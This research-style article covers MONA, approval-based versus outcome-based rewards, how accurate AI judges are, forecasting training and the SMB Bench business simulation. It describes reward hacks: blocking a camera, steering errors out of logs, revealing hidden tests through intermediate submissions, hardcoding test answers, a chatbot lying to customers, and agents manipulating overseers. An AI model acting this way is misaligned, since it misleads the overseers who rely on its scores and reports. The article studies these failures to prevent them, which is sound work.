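A company that simulated six months of maintenance and scored each patch on the result would have the same arrangement on a larger scale. If the simulated team relied on the error log, training could favour patches that kept errors out of the log, even though each patch got its own score.

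The score in the loan task was part of the problem because it was highest for decisions that used nationality. An overseer who perfectly predicted that score would have rewarded the same summaries. MONA worked in the main experiment because the overseer judged the summary on other grounds. Withholding real outcomes from the overseer therefore doesn't solve the problem if the overseer tries to predict a flawed measurement.

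### Six ways to build approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce an approval reward, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. The right-hand column shows how each would apply to the invoice patch.

| Where the approval comes from | For the invoice patch |
|---|---|
| 1. The overseer forecasts finishing the task personally | "Would this patch help me look after the billing code?" |
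| 2. The overseer forecasts the action's value if the agent carries on | "Will this patch help the agent's later work?" |
| 3. A stronger forecaster advises the overseer | Traders bet on next year's maintenance hours |
| 4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator or in reality | The overseer maintains the patched code and scores the result |
| 5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator | The agent maintains the code for six simulated months |
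| 6. The agent finishes the task in reality | The company scores the patch from six months of records |

The first option is very restrictive because the overseer must be able to carry out the whole plan. People can often evaluate a plan they couldn't have produced, so Farquhar and colleagues expect the second option to be right in many cases. They used it in their main language-model experiments.

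A stronger forecaster allows more ambitious plans but may understand a hack better than the overseer. Traders who noticed that a patch redirected the error messages would correctly predict few recorded errors, and the overseer would approve the patch without knowing why it looked good.

If the overseer finishes the task, the agent can nudge the overseer into unwittingly completing a hack, much as it nudged the frozen model. If the agent finishes it in a perfect simulator, the incentives are similar to those of ordinary reinforcement learning. A real simulator leaves things out, but at least training can't reward exploits that depend on what is missing. The last method is ordinary reinforcement learning.

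MONA also rules out scoring each step by working backwards from the final result, which is the approach in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). That approach is meant to identify the decisions that led to success, so the better it works, the more precisely it will also reward the first step of a successful hack.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, began to test how the source of approval affects the results. The comparison starts from result files that the original researchers had released, so the first two rows below are not a new training run:

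| Training in the camera task | Blocked the camera and hacked | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

For the last row, Heath replaced the ideal approval with two simple classifiers trained on sampled behaviour. One estimated the chance that an action was part of intended behaviour, and the other estimated the chance that it was part of a hack. The reward was the difference between the two estimates.

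The agent trained with this learned approver didn't hack, but it mostly failed at the task. It trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The result therefore doesn't show whether the approver prevents hacking or is too weak to teach the agent anything. With longer training, either the intended behaviour or the blocked camera could return.

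### Good actions that the overseer doesn't understand

In a 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move, now known as move 37, that top players first took for a blunder but recognised as brilliant after the game. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would have difficulty producing such a move, because an overseer who didn't see its value beforehand would not have approved of it. AlphaGo could safely learn from results because the rules of Go define winning exactly. When the score is less reliable, a baffling action with a high score may be brilliant or may exploit a fault in the score, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

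MONA can still exceed its overseer. Suppose the approval reward is the exact value of letting an expert take over after the action. The agent then picks the best first action given that the expert continues, and Farquhar and colleagues prove that always choosing this way does at least as well as the expert:

$$V_{\text{MONA}}(s) \ge V_{\text{expert}}(s)$$

where $V(s)$ is the expected total reward from state $s$. With approval based on the best possible policy instead of the expert's, MONA finds the best possible policy. Both results assume perfect training and exact forecasts, which nobody has for a company's codebase.

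The researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025. They thought reward hacking was still easy enough to find and fix, so the loss of performance wasn't worth it. That advice looks weaker since METR's June 2026 tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model used intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. This is a multi-step hack, because the model benefits from the exploit only in a later submission.

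The agent can also still persuade the overseer within a single step. MONA allows the agent to explain its action before the overseer scores it, although Farquhar and colleagues warn that this can make single-step hacking more likely. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, reports that models trained to score individual steps tend to reward plausible-looking steps over correct ones unless something anchors their scores. Under MONA, the overseer can't anchor its scores in what the action later caused, but it can still check a calculation or research the likely effects.

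The developer also has to decide what counts as a step. If a step is one command, an agent that takes 64 turns to fix a bug needs 64 approvals. If a step is the whole patch, the overseer gives only one score, but any trick in the patch becomes a single-step hack. In the test-writing task, the model sometimes wrote code that recognised each test's input and returned the stored answer. MONA did nothing to prevent this, and only the length penalty kept it from increasing the model's reward. The researchers recommend the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately.

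### Ngo's objections

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that short-sighted training would make agents much harder to train without making them clearly safer. An overseer who scores an email as the agent sends it has to know immediately whether it is good. In ordinary training, the overseer can give the email a score of 0, wait for the reply and reward that instead, and the algorithm then assigns credit to the email. To train AlphaGo by approval, somebody would have had to understand the advantages of its moves before it learned to play them. Ngo thought this would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades.

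Ngo also doubted that short-sighted training leads to short-sighted thinking. If the approval reflects an action's long-term value, an agent that plans far ahead will be good at choosing actions that earn approval. A developer can even turn any approval function $M$ into an ordinary reward with the same best policy:

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the next action. Suppose an action has an approval of 5 and the best action after it has 3. With $\gamma = 1$, the first action earns a reward of 2. An agent that acts well from then on collects 3 more, for a total of 5, so it ranks actions exactly as the approval did.

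Ngo acknowledged that this equivalence doesn't hold if the agent can interfere with its own training. But he thought an agent was very unlikely to discover serious tampering by accident, so one that tampered would already have wanted to. He therefore considered it more important to prevent the agent from developing that desire.

Training on the overseer's forecast makes it easier for an agent to stumble on manipulating the overseer. Ngo imagined an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda for AI. To score the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book, and the predicted propaganda may persuade the overseer before the agent has written it. A vaguer prediction would avoid this, but Ngo doubted it would be detailed enough to train an agent for something like building a rocket, where the choice of bolts matters months later.

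Rohin Shah, later senior author on the MONA paper, agreed that short-sighted training needn't produce short-sighted thinking and that approval requires more from the overseer. He defended approval, arguing that small errors in it are less likely to lead to disaster. One agent in a boat-racing game went in circles instead of finishing the race, and Shah argued that a person scoring its actions would not have approved. Somebody also has to forecast consequences that take a century to arrive, and he preferred that the human do it.

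Ngo replied that an overseer able to train a highly capable agent would have to work out the consequences of the agent's actions mentally, and might as well look at the real ones. Shah hoped instead for overseers more capable than the agent, such as a slow team of people and AI systems training a single fast model. They broadly agreed that their main disagreement was whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences.

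Shah also suggested that an overseer could watch a whole episode and then approve or disapprove of each action. Ngo objected that a series of manipulative actions could win the overseer's approval for every one of them. Shah's later paper supports this objection, since MONA rules out approval based on observed consequences, and the frozen model in the loan task produced a similar failure.

The experiments also weaken Ngo's equivalence argument as a practical objection. An ordinary reward that matches the approval exists, but developers usually add up imperfect scores for each step instead of calculating it, and this was enough to teach hacking in the test-writing and loan tasks. Ngo's concern about the goals a model develops still stands. In their blog post *MONA*, which shares the paper's short title, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah credit him with much of the worry that an agent might choose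 one action that commits its future selves to its own goals. Training wouldn't reward this, but it might still produce an agent that does it.

### Why hindsight and MONA recommend opposite things

Liang and colleagues found that a chatbot learned to lie when customers rated it before seeing what they had bought. Those ratings were a form of approval, because customers scored the conversation by what they expected to follow from it. Liang and colleagues object to forecasts because the AI can change them through what it says. Farquhar and colleagues' theorem likewise implies that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the approval it receives. Farquhar and colleagues reply that misleading a customer is a single-step hack, and that hindsight feedback addresses it in a way that makes multi-step hacks possible again. For future superhuman models, they think it is safer to keep the forecast and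 help the overseer detect single-step hacks by other means.

The experiments don't settle this, because each had a different fault built in. Showing the judge the outcome helped in the shop, where customers' forecasts were easy to mislead but the product table gave the right answer about every television and the chatbot couldn't alter it. In the loan task, hiding the outcome helped. The final score there rewarded decisions that the researchers didn't want, while the score for the summary gave no credit for using nationality.

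Both forecasts and outcome records can make a billing patch look better than it is. A misleading description of patch A may lead the overseer to forecast too good a result, an error that six months of honest records would correct. If A disables the maintenance log, the records will favour it too, but an overseer who never consults them won't reward A for disabling the log. The better choice depends on whether the company can protect its records or its judge. Judging by outcomes works better when the agent can't alter the records, such as payment records held by a bank. Forecasts are safer if the agent runs the monitoring used to score it.

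Training can combine the overseer's forecast with some observed results. For an agent that uses a computer, Shah would let the overseer see the immediate result of each action, which should prevent simple mistakes such as approving a click on the wrong link. The MONA paper also describes a version that counts real rewards for a fixed number of steps and relies on the overseer's approval to account for everything later. The company could count the first week's bug reports on a patch and forecast the other 25 weeks, but this would reward the AI for hiding bugs from users for a week.

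## How early judgements compare with results, and judges trained on results

An overseer who approves actions by forecasting their effects can help only if the forecasts are roughly right. Researchers can test this by asking experts to score a plan, having someone carry it out, and asking experts to score it again after seeing the results.

### Research ideas before and after somebody tried them

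Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, ran this test on research ideas about prompting language models. The ideas came from an earlier study, where reviewers had scored them as proposals. Human experts had written some of them, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the rest. For the new study, 43 researchers named the topics they preferred, and each received a random idea on one of them without knowing whether a human or the AI had written it. Nineteen got human ideas and 24 got AI ideas. They each spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a four-page paper. They could change details such as the datasets, but not the method. Then 58 expert reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the papers and the code.

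| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The later scores are hindsight feedback, like the ratings that RLHS collected after simulated purchases, except that the results here were real.

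Before execution, reviewers expected the AI ideas to be more effective by 1.17 points. Afterwards, the human ideas led by 0.66 points, but this lead could easily be chance. The reviewers wrote 181 reviews, four or five for each project. If every review counts as a separate observation, the human lead is significant, with a p-value of 0.01. But when a method fails, all its reviewers read about the same failure, so five low scores may reflect a single weak idea. Counting each idea once means comparing 19 averages with 24, which raises the p-value to 0.27. That figure includes a correction for testing four measures. The uncorrected p-value, about 0.20, implies that the data are compatible with AI ideas being anywhere from about 1.7 points worse to 0.4 points better.

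The fall in the AI ideas' scores is much clearer. They lost 1.88 points on effectiveness, while the human ideas lost 0.05 (p = 0.003 for the difference, even when each idea counts once). Si and colleagues explain that comparing an idea with its own earlier score removes differences in quality between ideas. That can't have removed much here, because the early and late effectiveness scores were barely correlated (0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ones). The result is clearer mainly because it combines the AI ideas' early lead with their later deficit. So it is strong evidence that the first reviewers overrated AI ideas relative to human ones, but only weak evidence that the AI ideas were worse.

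The early effectiveness scores were almost exactly right on average for human ideas but nearly 2 points too high for AI ideas, so checking them on human ideas alone would not have revealed the error. The scores were also poor at predicting which ideas within each group would do best, though with 24 AI ideas the true correlation for that group could be anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54.

### What the first reviewers overlooked

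Si and colleagues compared the written comments from the two stages. Reviewers of proposals often assumed the method would work. One wrote that a proposal would deserve publication if its experiments showed a significant improvement. After execution, nearly all reviewers considered how well the method had performed, and many raised problems that almost nobody had mentioned before, such as missing comparisons with existing methods, high computing costs and poor generalisation.

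A careful reader could have found some of these problems in the proposal. For example, the plan itself shows that it lacks a strong comparison, so a better judge, or one with a longer checklist, might have caught that. It is harder to know whether the method beats its rivals without running it.

The researchers who carried out the ideas might also have made them worse, but this explains little of the gap. They made about three changes to each idea, all to details of the experiments. The change most likely to matter was dropping human evaluations from six AI ideas because they proved too slow or expensive, but leaving out all six ideas didn't change the conclusions. One of the six had promised ratings from native speakers of several languages, which an early reviewer singled out as a possible major contribution. The researcher used a language model instead, and a later reviewer counted the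 lack of human ratings against the paper. This shows how an immediate assessment can reward a promise that takes no effort to write. Another AI idea relied on a dataset that didn't exist.

The AI ideas came from a 2024 model and covered only prompting techniques, so the gap may differ in size for current models and other kinds of research. Judges can still be drawn to well-written text. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) reports a blind study of 26 pairs of ideas, each containing a version that researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite. A judge who read only the final text preferred the rewrite in ten pairs, and being able to look up other papers didn't prevent this. Nobody ran the rewrites, so some may have been better.

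### Scoring single actions with the whole episode in view

Early judgements of single actions can also be compared with results in a short task. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as judges in ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household chores. Three were decision models, which return a choice or a score instead of writing text, and three were ordinary language models answering the same questions.

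Some tasks have steps that must be done in order, such as heating a mug before putting it on a table. All six models did badly on these tasks when they chose the actions themselves. One of the decision models, JEV, completed 71% of tasks with two independent parts but only 15% of tasks with ordered parts. When the agent was at the table holding a cold mug, JEV gave an average probability of 64% to putting the mug down and 15% to steps towards heating it. When the researchers removed the table from the goal, the probability of steps towards heating rose to 78%, so JEV could identify the right step but favoured the easier one when the goal included both.

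Liu and colleagues then showed each model recordings of such moments from runs that ended in success, and asked whether the agent's next action had helped. JEV's average score was 0.41 when the recording stopped at the action and 0.59 when it continued to the end. The other five models' scores also rose. In one recording, an agent put a cold mug in a cabinet, took it out again, heated it and put it back. These are JEV's scores for three of its actions:

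| Action | Recording stops at the action | Plus the immediate result | Whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Open the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Heat the mug | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

Seeing slightly further ahead made the judge's scores for the cabinet and microwave steps less accurate, because the mug did go into the cabinet and opening the microwave had not yet achieved anything. A first-day score for a billing patch has the same weakness. Seeing the whole episode corrected most of these errors, but the judge still gave 0.60 to putting the cold mug in the cabinet, which the agent had to undo.

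JEV's scores also depend on the question it is asked. In 462 other recordings, the researchers compared actions that completed part of the task with actions that changed nothing. When they showed JEV the whole episode and asked whether each action had helped, it scored the useful actions 0.36 higher than the useless ones in the same recording. When they asked how likely the task was to succeed after each action, the difference was only 0.05. A judge who has seen the ending knows whether the task succeeded, and that outcome is the same for every action in the episode.

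These scores also worked as a training signal. The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with GRPO. To give actions in the same attempt different credit, they added half of the difference between JEV's score for an action and its average score across all attempts at that task:

$$A_{i,t} = A^{\text{out}}_{i,t} + 0.5\,(s_{i,t} - \bar{s})$$

Here $A^{\text{out}}_{i,t}$ is the usual advantage of action $t$ in attempt $i$, $s_{i,t}$ is JEV's score for it, and $\bar{s}$ is the average score. The table gives the trained models' success rates in ALFWorld and in WebShop, a simulated online store.

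| What JEV saw and was asked | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| No scores from JEV | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Up to the action: will the task succeed? | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| Up to the action: did it help? | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| Whole episode: will the task succeed? | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Whole episode: did it help? | 82.9% | 71.4% |

JEV itself completed only 42.9% of the ALFWorld tasks, so a judge can help train a policy to complete tasks that the judge mostly fails. JEV's scores cost $22 to $30 per training run with the best combination. The smaller differences may not be reliable, because the figures without JEV come from an earlier paper and the researchers don't report repeating the training, though they evaluated each trained model three times.

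When the judge saw only the beginning of the episode, the two questions produced almost equally good policies, so asking whether an action helped no longer had an advantage. To know at that point that opening the microwave will help, a judge has to foresee that the agent will heat the mug and bring it back. The models lacked this kind of foresight when they acted. A judge who must approve each action before it runs always sees only the beginning. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend judges that assess whether an action helped for scoring finished episodes, and consider them less suitable for filtering actions as they happen.

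Under MONA, the overseer deliberately scores actions without seeing their results, because hindsight scores can also reward the first step of a multi-step hack. The ALFWorld results suggest that withholding this information makes judgements worse, at least for actions whose value depends on what follows. But the ALFWorld episodes lasted at most 30 actions, and everything that mattered had happened by the end. Nobody has shown that the same judges could identify which patch had helped from six months of a company's records.

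### When the right answer is an expert's opinion

Many plans have no results to compare with a judge's score, so researchers compare that score with experts' scores instead. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) did this for AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals. Four researchers read each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

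Before the discussions, researchers agreed with colleagues from the other pair only 53% of the time about which of two proposals was better. Agreement was 68% for judgements made with strong confidence after discussion. The test includes only those strongly confident judgements where the scores differed by at least 2 points out of 5. This left 92 pairs of proposals, and Baig and colleagues estimate that another expert would agree with the judgements on them 77% of the time.

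The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the experts' favourite in 60% of pairs when it reasoned for as long as possible, and in 48% with little reasoning. The other models scored close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Because there were so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

The judges erred partly because they focused on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, though their instructions told them not to. When the researchers hid the question, the judges' accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs that shared a question. A policy trained on such a judge could raise its score by echoing the question more closely, without proposing better research.

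Even a perfect score on this test would only show that a model agrees with the experts, because nobody carried out the proposals. The experts were also judging AI-written research plans, which reviewers overrated in the execution study, though the plans in that study came from an older model and a different field. According to one reader's comment on *TASTE*, the experts had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. Baig and colleagues found that the most common reason the experts disagreed, in 23% of cases, was that they made different predictions, for example about whether a technique would generalise, which only results could settle.

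*LLMs Don't Have Superhuman Research Taste* describes another test, TastyBench, which ranks papers by how quickly other papers cite them and checks whether models can predict the ranking. Citations are a real, later outcome, but they are still a surrogate for useful research because a famous author or a fashionable topic also attracts them.

### Training on events that resolve later

Si and colleagues suggest training models on past results to predict which ideas will work. Two other groups have trained language models this way to forecast news events, where the correct answers become known without extra work.

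In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) picked a date in the past and used articles published by then to generate training questions about whether some event would happen later. The model being trained, Qwen3-32B, was given only information from before that date and estimated the probability of the event. A separate language model, which stayed unchanged during training, used later articles to decide whether the event had happened. It didn't see the forecasts, so persuasive arguments in them couldn't influence its decision. The researchers discarded questions that it couldn't answer confidently.

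The reward was the log score:

$$r = y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the forecast and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 90% earns −0.11 if the event happens and −2.30 if it doesn't, so overconfidence is expensive. If events of some kind really happen 70% of the time, always forecasting 70% earns −0.61 on average, while always forecasting 90% earns −0.76. The model does best by giving the probability it has most reason to believe.

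The researchers trained the model with GRPO, using four forecasts for each question. The 5,120 training questions were dated from July 2024 to January 2025 and covered events after the model's knowledge cutoff. The answers were already available, so the researchers didn't have to wait for them.

The researchers tested the model on 293 later questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They report the Brier score, the average of $(p-y)^2$, and the calibration error, which measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies. For example, if a model gives each of a set of events an 80% chance and only 60% of them happen, its calibration error there is 20 points. Lower is better for both.

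| Metaculus questions | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3-235B, not trained this way | 0.211 | 0.191 |

The original model was barely better than a forecaster who always answers 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. Training cut the model's Brier score by 27%, halved its calibration error and made it outperform a model seven times its size. The trained model also did better than the original on 500 held-out questions of the kind used in training.

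*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to forecast events that hadn't happened yet. Every day, the system collected about 2,000 possible questions from 72 websites and kept 500, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on a given day would be 84 or 85°F. At 8 p.m., the agent searched the web and gave a probability for each question, and the system stored everything the agent had done. At 8:30 p.m. the next day, the system looked up the answers, calculated a reward of $-(p-y)^2$ for each stored forecast, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $y$ is the outcome, and updated the agent.

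Han and colleagues trained three small open models in this way for eight days, then gave the same 500 new questions to the version saved after each day. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved over the eight days. The models also got better at questions that asked for a number or a choice between several options, although they hadn't trained on either kind. Some of their skill may come from prediction market odds, which nothing stopped them from looking up.

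Feedback from delayed outcomes worked here, although the delay was only a day. On average, 36% of questions had no answer available in time, and the system discarded them. For questions about temperatures and football matches, this mostly wastes data. But a company that discarded every patch whose effects hadn't appeared by a deadline would lose examples of the slow failures it most needs to learn from. Han and colleagues leave longer delays to future work.

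### The outcome that nobody observes

Both systems can score every forecast against a single outcome because the forecasts don't affect it, an advantage that a company judging its agent's actions lacks. The temperature in Dallas, for example, is the same whatever the agent predicts. If an agent makes four forecasts of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, the next day's weather shows which was best, and training can compare them immediately. Turtel and colleagues describe such outcomes as independent of the model.

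An action changes its own outcome. If an agent writes four patches for a billing bug, the company can merge only one. Suppose it merges patch A and loses 6 hours over six months. To know whether A was a bad choice, the company needs to know what would have happened with patch B:

$$\text{effect of choosing A over B} = Y(A) - Y(B)$$

where $Y$ is the hours saved with each patch. The records contain $Y(A)$, but no amount of waiting will reveal $Y(B)$. A loss of 6 hours might mean that A was careless, or that the tax rules changed and B would have lost 10.

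Research ideas are easier to judge than a company's decisions in this respect, because a researcher can run a new method and existing ones on the same data. The effectiveness score in the execution study makes this comparison. ALFWorld can also restart a task as often as training requires, but a working company can't go back and try a different decision under the same conditions.

The company could instead train a model to forecast what happens after each kind of patch and use it as the judge. But an excellent forecaster can still be a bad judge. Suppose that patches can include extra safety checks, which reduce the chance of an outage in every system:

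| Chance of an outage | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile systems | 70% | 60% |
| Sturdy systems | 10% | 5% |

In the past, engineers added the checks only to fragile systems, and the records don't show which systems those were. A forecaster trained on the records learns that outages follow 60% of patches with checks and 10% of patches without them. Both figures are perfectly calibrated, so changing them would not improve the forecaster's log score. But if the company uses the forecasts as rewards, training teaches the agent to leave the checks out. The outage rate in fragile systems then rises from 60% to 70%.

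Adding the checks at random would fix this. With equal numbers of fragile and sturdy systems, outages would follow 32.5% of patches with checks and 40% of those without, and the forecaster would learn that checks help. But random assignment reveals only the average effect of a kind of patch, and it requires the company to merge some patches it expects to be worse. It also takes many patches when outcomes are noisy. In the earlier billing example, the company needed about 290 of each kind.

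The forecaster's own mistakes can also become permanent once the company acts on its forecasts. If the forecaster wrongly predicts that an unusual repair will cause trouble, the company rejects the repair and never discovers the mistake. The company does eventually discover the mistake when it merges a bad patch that the forecaster predicted was safe, so further training would correct excessive optimism more readily than excessive caution. A forecaster of Dallas weather doesn't have this problem, because the actual temperature can be observed whatever the forecast was.

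## A simulated business with effects that arrive weeks later

Researchers can restart a simulated company from any day, whereas a real company that has merged patch A can't go back six months and merge patch B instead. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) introduces SMB Bench, a simulated business that tests whether models cope with the late effects of their own decisions. In it, a model buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler for 90 simulated days.

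All three researchers work at Oro AI, a company that builds agents. Its blog post *Anthropic Exposed AI Commerce’s Biggest Problem. We’re Fixing It* describes a plan to offer shopping agents and a way for buyers to tell good agents from bad ones. The company therefore benefits if businesses believe today's agents need more testing and training. The researchers have published the records of their runs, so outsiders can check them.

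### Ninety mornings

The wholesaler sells 18 to 20 perishable products to walk-in shoppers and to six regular customers, such as restaurants and caterers. At 5 a.m. each day, the model starts a new conversation. Its only information about earlier days comes from the business records and its own notebook. It compares suppliers' offers, places orders and updates the notebook. Fixed rules then simulate the rest of the day.

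Some effects of these orders are hard to see. If a product sells 9 kg in a 16-hour day but is out of stock for 8 of those hours, shoppers probably wanted about 18 kg, but the sales records show only 9. A model that orders 9 kg next time will run out again, and the new records will seem to confirm that 9 kg was enough.

Regular customers who receive short deliveries order less in the following weeks. After three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short, a customer's orders fall by two-thirds. The model can prevent this by switching on protection for a customer, which makes the wholesaler buy whatever is missing at a local market at 6 a.m. But the local market charges about 2.5 times the wholesale price, and these purchases use up cash that the wholesaler needs for later stock. If the cash runs out, the protection stops working.

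Each of six businesses appears in three versions: a normal quarter, a customer-loss quarter and a supplier-shock quarter. Customers react to short deliveries in every version except the normal one. In the supplier-shock quarter, the cheapest supplier also becomes much less reliable for orders placed from day 21. All three versions look identical on the first morning, so the model has to work out from later events which one it is in.

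### Charging for what happens after day 90

If the score were simply the cash in the bank on the last day, a model could save money by making short deliveries in the final week, because customers would cut their orders after the evaluation window had closed. SMB Bench instead scores the change in the value of the business:

$$\text{Profit} = R - C_{\text{goods}} - C_{\text{waste}} - C_{\text{short}} - C_{\text{ops}} - C_{\text{lost}}$$

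Here $R$ is revenue, $C_{\text{goods}}$ is the cost of the produce sold, $C_{\text{short}}$ is the 5% compensation customers get for short deliveries, and $C_{\text{ops}}$ is running costs. The other two terms deal with the end of the quarter.

$C_{\text{lost}}$ is a reserve for lost orders. If earlier short deliveries have reduced what customers order, the score drops by 30% of the price of the next 28 days' missing orders. For a customer who used to order $100 of produce a day and now orders $60, the deduction is 28 × $40 × 0.3 = $336.

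$C_{\text{waste}}$ includes leftover stock that the wholesaler is unlikely to sell before it expires. Without this write-down, a model could overbuy in the last week and count the surplus as an asset at full cost. In one training run, the model had a book gain of $7,135, which would have beaten the $6,576 scored by the earlier run it was competing with. But it had ordered 3,458 kg in the last five days, and it lost with a final score of $6,276. Most of the drop came from an $808 write-off.

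These charges block the obvious tricks, but the end of the window still affects behaviour. One trained model planned to buy nothing on the last day because anything arriving later would be worthless when the window closed. A real wholesaler would need that produce the next morning. The reserve also stops after 28 days, so it understates the cost of losing a customer for good.

Other simulated shops penalize fewer delayed harms. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* scores a simulated year of running a vending machine by the final bank balance. *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) simulates an online clothes shop. Its final score includes fines for unshipped orders and counts leftover stock only at salvage value, but deducts nothing for customers who would buy less later. After auditing 756 runs for reward hacks, the researchers closed every exploit they had found and wrote a program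 that tries all of them. That program now averages 0.04, while honest trading programs score between 0.46 and 0.76. This does not protect against exploits that nobody has found yet.

### Sixteen models and a fixed rule

Bansal and colleagues ran 16 models three times on each of the 18 tasks and obtained 859 valid runs. For comparison, they wrote a fixed buying rule that orders enough to cover expected sales plus a small buffer. It earned an average of $6,412 per quarter. A scripted expert, which also protects every customer from the first day and combines orders to save on fees, earned $10,795 using only information available to the models.

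Three models beat the fixed rule and none beat the scripted expert. The table shows these three and some of the others:

| Average profit per quarter | All quarters | Normal | Customers react |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 | $10,145 | $6,551 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 | $9,346 | $6,881 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 | $12,545 | $4,640 |
| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 | $10,051 | $4,592 |
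| Claude Opus 5.5 | $907 | $9,401 | −$3,340 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −$3,036 | $7,745 | −$8,426 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −$8,667 | −$117 | −$12,942 |

Fifteen of the 16 models were profitable on average in normal quarters, but only five were when customers reacted. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly matched the fixed rule in normal quarters, but when customers reacted, its result fell by about $12,700, compared with about $5,500 for the rule. A benchmark with only normal quarters would have made many of these models look far more capable of running the business.

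Excessive caution caused much of the models' poor performance. In a closer study of nine models, all of them bought less produce than the fixed rule did, and runs with smaller purchases generally earned less. In 107 of the 136 cases where models wrote down a demand forecast, they stocked less than 60% of the forecast amount. GPT-6 Astra noted that broccoli had been out of stock for seven days in a row and planned a modest increase, but its orders stayed low and broccoli ran out on nine of the next ten days.

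### Writing down the cause without acting on it

The nine models completed 323 quarters in which customers reacted to short deliveries. In 69 of them (21.4%), the model wrote that its own short deliveries had caused the fall in orders. It both wrote this and protected all six customers within three days in only 12 quarters (3.7%). Grok 4.7 identified the cause in 26 runs but never acted on it that quickly.

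The quarters outside the 3.7% didn't necessarily go badly. Some models protected their customers before there was anything to diagnose, and protection that a model switched on in the first two days doesn't count as a response. By day 14, Gemini 4 Argon had protected every customer, and GPT-6 Astra had protected 93.5% of customers' product lines. A model can also understand a problem without writing it down.

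Comparing customer-loss quarters with normal ones tests for learning without relying on the notes. If models learn from losing customers, they should add more protection when customers react than when they don't. Between day 14 and the end of the quarter, the average difference was only 1.5 percentage points, and no model clearly added more protection in customer-loss quarters. Claude Fable 5.1 added 13 points in customer-loss quarters but 26 in normal ones, so its 13-point increase is not evidence that it learned from losing customers.

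Some models drew conclusions before the evidence could have arrived. Grok 4.7 saw no drop in orders in eight days of history, concluded that short deliveries did no harm, and left protection off until it saw a drop. It reached the same conclusion in the normal and customer-loss versions of one business. This was harmless in the normal version, but in the customer-loss version, the unprotected customers' orders fell to between 11% and 20% of their original level.

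Gemini 4 Argon did better in one run, partly by luck. It had protected two of its six customers on day 2. On the morning of day 10, it compared the two groups, found that only the unprotected customers had cut their orders, and protected them too. It could see from the two protected customers what would have happened without the short deliveries.

In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) found a similar gap between diagnosis and action when four models managed an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. The models named 84–88% of the hidden problems, such as a congested port, usually within a week. Two of them still had higher costs than a rule that used none of the warning signs. The models diagnosed problems much better than those in SMB Bench, but their task was easier in that the prompt described the possible problems and nothing the models did could cause them.

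The two costly models seem to have overreacted. During a two-week canal closure, DeepSeek-V4-Pro paid for air freight, fixed its shipping rates for four weeks and ordered 80 units, although customers were buying about 20 a week and 117 were already on the way. Counting how often a model acts on its diagnosis would reward this overreaction. Deb and Krishnan also warn against reading too much into shortages that follow a correct diagnosis. Models ran out of stock more often in weeks when they had noticed a problem than in weeks when they had missed one, probably because severe problems are easier to notice.

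### Replaying a morning

A note that calls for more stock might be wrong, in which case ignoring it does no harm. SMB Bench can test whether the note was right because a run's random events, such as shoppers' demand and late trucks, can stay the same while the orders change. The researchers repeat the recorded actions up to a chosen morning, place a different order, and let the quarter continue. The difference in profit between the two versions of the quarter is the effect of the new order. Unrelated events mostly affect both versions equally, so researchers need far fewer comparisons than a real company would.

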